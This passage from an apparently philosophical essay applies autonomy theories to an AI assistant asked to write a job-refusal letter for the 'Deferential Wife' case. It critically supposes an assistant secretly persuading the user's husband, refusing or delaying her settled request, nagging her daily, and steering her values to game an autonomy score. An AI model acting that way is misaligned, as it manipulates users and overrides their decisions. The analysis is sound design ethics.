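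They also propose that the less confident a system is about someone's preferences, the more it should protect that person's ability to shape their own future. They borrow the concept of empowerment, which measures how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. This proposal suits the Deferential Wife's case fairly well, since the assistant has reason to doubt that her request reflects a settled preference, and it could ask the firm to hold the post. But an assistant that stayed uncertain would keep asking for extensions, and she might reasonably want the matter closed.

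### Counting accounts

If the scales have no common unit, a designer can use only the rankings. The designer compares the actions two at a time and prefers the one that more accounts rank higher. Giving her facts and practice wins every comparison, by four accounts to one against both doing as she asks and prompting reflection, and by three to two against each of the other two actions.

The outcome depends on which accounts the designer counts as separate. Endorsement and history are both procedural, so a designer might treat them as one, and facts and practice would then tie with improving her position at two accounts each. If the designer also counts the worth of her options separately from her control, improving her position would probably win by three to two, because the job stays available. Philosophers don't divide their theories so that each carries equal weight, and publishing a variation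 on an account doesn't make that account more likely to be true.

A majority vote among the accounts also gives her own opinion oddly little weight. Under four accounts, reflection, facts and a better position all rank above doing as she asks, and under three, even a refusal does. Only endorsement relies on what she approves of now, so her considered view of her own life counts as one vote in five. Most people would think it should count for more in a decision about where she works.

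### Mackenzie's three dimensions

In her chapter for Veltman and Piper, Catriona Mackenzie argues that philosophers talk past one another because they look for a single set of conditions for autonomy. She distinguishes three dimensions, each of which comes in degrees:

- **Self-determination** means having the freedom and opportunity to make and carry out important choices about what to value, who to be and what to do.
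- **Self-governance** means having the skills to make choices that fit one's own identity. It includes competence, such as understanding information and controlling oneself, and authenticity, for which she prefers Christman's test of whether a person would feel alienated from her motives.
- **Self-authorization** means regarding oneself as entitled to run one's own life. It involves being ready to answer to others, having appropriate self-respect and self-trust, and being recognized by others as someone who decides.

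The dimensions affect one another. A woman with few opportunities may come to think that she deserves no more, and a woman whom everyone ignores may stop trusting her judgment. But a person can also be strong in one dimension and weak in another, which explains many of the disputes. Someone living under a brutal regime may have firm commitments and defend them bravely, so she governs and authorizes herself but has little self-determination. A rich man with many opportunities may not know what he cares about.

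Mackenzie uses this to correct Oshana. She agrees that a person under someone else's control lacks something important, but thinks Oshana goes too far by making freedom from such control a condition of self-governance, when it is part of self-determination instead. On this view, the Deferential Wife could have a good deal of self-governance but little self-determination, and nobody has to decide whether she is "really" autonomous.

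Most of the scores in the table fit this scheme. Endorsement, history and reasons concern self-governance, and control concerns self-determination. The strong content test has no obvious place in the scheme, since Mackenzie doesn't limit what an autonomous person may choose. The table has no score for self-authorization.

Suppose a designer averages the three self-governance scores first and then averages the result with control. Facts and practice get 0.77 for self-governance and 0.30 for control, or 0.53 overall. Improving her position gets 0.53 and 0.80, or 0.67, so it wins, mainly because grouping the inner accounts reduces their combined weight. Adding self-authorization as a third equal part would change the choice only if facts and practice raised it by at least 0.27 more than improving her position did. Mackenzie doesn't propose this calculation or give any weights. The grouping explains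 why people disagree, not how to decide what to do.

She does suggest that thresholds should vary with context. In a democracy, citizens should have extensive opportunities and liberties, but the standard for counting as self-governing should be quite low. In medicine, she thinks the most relevant questions may be whether a patient is competent, whether the decision is authentically hers and whether she can answer for it.

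This is more useful to a designer than weights, because with a threshold the assistant can tell when it has done enough. But someone has to decide what kind of context a request belongs to, and the refusal letter fits two. If the assistant treats the letter like a medical decision, it checks that she understands the offer and stands by her choice, and then writes it. If the assistant treats the letter as part of her position as a citizen, it starts with her bank account and her chances of finding work.

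Mackenzie recommends measuring opportunities with capabilities theory, which focuses on what people are actually able to do and be. Ingrid Robeyns, for example, lists fourteen capabilities that matter for gender equality in Western societies, including mobility, education, paid and domestic work, and control over one's time. An assistant could use such a list to look for capabilities the Deferential Wife lacks. This avoids the problem of counting forty versions of a holiday, because more of a capability she already has doesn't make up for one that is missing.

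Mackenzie also denies that a low score justifies overruling anyone. If other people's treatment has damaged someone's ability to govern their own life, Mackenzie argues, that is a reason to change the treatment and support that person. She holds that everyone has the same claim to respect, although the dimensions come in degrees. For a designer, respect would be a fixed rule and the dimensions would be targets.

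### Killmister's four dimensions

Killmister's *Taking the Measure of Autonomy* (2018) also divides autonomy into dimensions but connects them all to the idea of governing oneself. Each concerns commitments that a person takes on and then keeps or breaks. In a review of the book, Mitchell-Yellin describes them as follows.

| Dimension | What raises it | How a person can fall short |
|---|---|---|
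| Self-definition | Values, beliefs and goals that fit together | Valuing thrift and also valuing a life of luxury |
| Self-realisation | Intending what one judges best, and doing what one intends | Weakness of will, or a false belief that spoils the plan |
| Self-unification | Actions and intentions that fit one's values | Acting against a value one still holds |
| Self-constitution | Taking on commitments, deliberating seriously and bringing the two together | Having few commitments, or being in too much pain to deliberate |

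Killmister calls the first three dimensions local autonomy and the fourth global autonomy. Self-constitution also sets a minimum threshold for being an agent whose consent matters and whom others should not treat paternalistically.

On this theory, the Deferential Wife has high local autonomy because her few commitments fit together and she keeps them, but low global autonomy because she takes on so few of her own. Mitchell-Yellin reports that Killmister sees her as in a double bind, able to raise either kind of autonomy only by lowering the other. Walsh describes a similar puzzle, asking how a concept of choice can explain "the choice not to choose".

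The invented scores show something similar, since every action other than doing as she asks lowers her endorsement. According to the theory, this is because starting to care about the job would give her a commitment that conflicts with her old ones, and for a time she would live up to her commitments less well than before. An assistant that scored local autonomy each week would try to prevent this drop. But the loss need not last, because she might eventually make room for both her work and her marriage. To allow for that, a designer would have to measure her autonomy again after a year or two, by which time the assistant would have influenced much else.

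Killmister's fourth dimension, self-constitution, also closes a loophole. Mitchell-Yellin discusses a woman who drops every value, belief and goal that might conflict with another, until she has no commitments left to conflict and just goes with the flow. An assistant maximizing only the first three dimensions could lead its users in that direction, since it is easier to give up a goal than to achieve it. Killmister holds that such a woman isn't governing herself, because her self-constitution is very low. Mitchell-Yellin thinks that even the local dimensions should require some commitments that fit together. That seems the safer choice for a designer, because the assistant would then not be rewarded for leading users to drop their commitments.

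The theory leaves two other loopholes. Killmister holds that a person can autonomously resolve a conflict between a value and an intention by changing either one. That may be right when the person makes the change herself, but an assistant rewarded for unity would change whichever was easier, as it did with the smoker. Killmister also accepts that a thoroughly manipulated person could count as autonomous. She rejects a requirement that attitudes have the right history because she thinks it would also rule out much of early childhood education, including the parts that teach children to govern themselves.

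Mitchell-Yellin suggests a way around this. Valuing something may consist partly in responding to it appropriately over time, for instance by worrying when it is in danger and being glad when it does well. If so, a hypnotist's subject would not yet value what the hypnotist made her want. This ingenious suggestion gives less protection against an assistant than against a hypnotist, because an assistant talks to its user every day and can encourage those responses until she does value the thing.

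### A floor under the targets

Buss and Narayan's minimal view could supply such a rule, as a minimum protection against being overridden while the assistant pursues a more demanding target. The Deferential Wife is a healthy adult whom nobody is coercing, so if she still wants the letter after hearing about the salary, the assistant writes it, and her approval settles the question instead of counting as one of five considerations.

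The floor excludes less than it seems to. It allows the assistant to raise the subject of the job every morning, since nagging isn't coercion, and to persuade her husband behind her back to put the house in both names. It might also allow the assistant to refuse to write the letter, because she remains free to write it herself, although for someone who depends on the assistant, a refusal has nearly the same effect as being overruled.

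It also depends on knowing whether anyone is coercing her. If her husband reads her messages and has threatened her, writing the letter at her request carries out his decision. The assistant could ask once whether she would prefer to talk about it somewhere he can't see, which would do little harm if there is no threat. It can't be sure of the answer, and a rule that suspended her authority whenever the assistant suspected coercion would again subject women who seem to be in her situation to paternalism.

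### Where the accounts agree

The accounts disagree about the letter but agree more about how the assistant should treat her while she decides. Three practices have wide support: giving her truthful information, not influencing her in hidden ways, and making sure she has a real way to leave.

Truthful information matters most on reasons-responsive accounts. Christman also requires a person to have an adequate account of her history, and a person can't control finances she has been misled about. Lee lists misinformation, brainwashing, indoctrination, blackmail and threats as standard examples of influences that undermine autonomy. Strict endorsement accounts are the exception, because a person can wholeheartedly approve of a motive that rests on a lie.

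There is less agreement about which truths to tell. An assistant could tell the Deferential Wife the truth about the salary, the pension and the number of wives who regret giving up work, and say nothing about couples who regret moving. Philosophers also disagree about whether some claims count as information. Hill would say it is a moral fact that she is her husband's equal. On Killmister's view, false values need not reduce autonomy, so an assistant built on that view would have no reason to correct her if she denied being his equal.

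Historical accounts chiefly rule out hidden influence. *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) also explains the harm of adaptive preferences in this way. The fox's change of mind about the grapes has a cause he can't be aware of, so he hasn't decided on the new preference for himself. An assistant that slips accounting into a conversation to make the idea seem like a woman's own does something similar to her, though she could find out later.

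Here too, some scores don't reflect what most philosophers would condemn, since control rises just as much if the assistant persuades her husband in secret. So the agreement is mostly among philosophers, who care about more than autonomy. Adding up the scores won't reproduce that agreement, so the designer has to write it in as a rule.

Oshana counts a real way to leave as part of autonomy, and Raz counts it as part of having adequate options. Friedman can support it too, because she thinks reflection under threat is less likely to show what a woman cares about. Christman keeps social conditions out of his definition of autonomy, but he still wants a just society to guarantee basic capabilities and liberties. Mackenzie explains that he treats these as requirements of justice because they enable people to be autonomous. An endorsement account gives the assistant no reason to help her with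 a bank account, and no reason to object unless having one unsettles her.

People disagree about how easy leaving should be. The woman who enters a convent may think that keeping her flat would spoil her vow, and the savers in the Philippines chose an account they couldn't withdraw from until a set date. The Deferential Wife might refuse a bank account of her own because she sees it as preparing for a divorce. An assistant that maximized her ability to leave would keep pressing her, while one that aimed only to secure a minimum ability to leave could explain how to open an account, make sure she knew where to find help, and drop the subject.

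None of this settles whether the assistant should send the letter. Most of the accounts would support giving her the facts on both sides, telling her that the firm might hold the post for six months, and explaining why the assistant is mentioning this. If she then says that she has thought about it and wants to refuse, an assistant maximizing control still has a reason to delay, and one that judges the content of her choice still has a reason to decline to help. Under the minimal floor, the assistant writes a gracious refusal.
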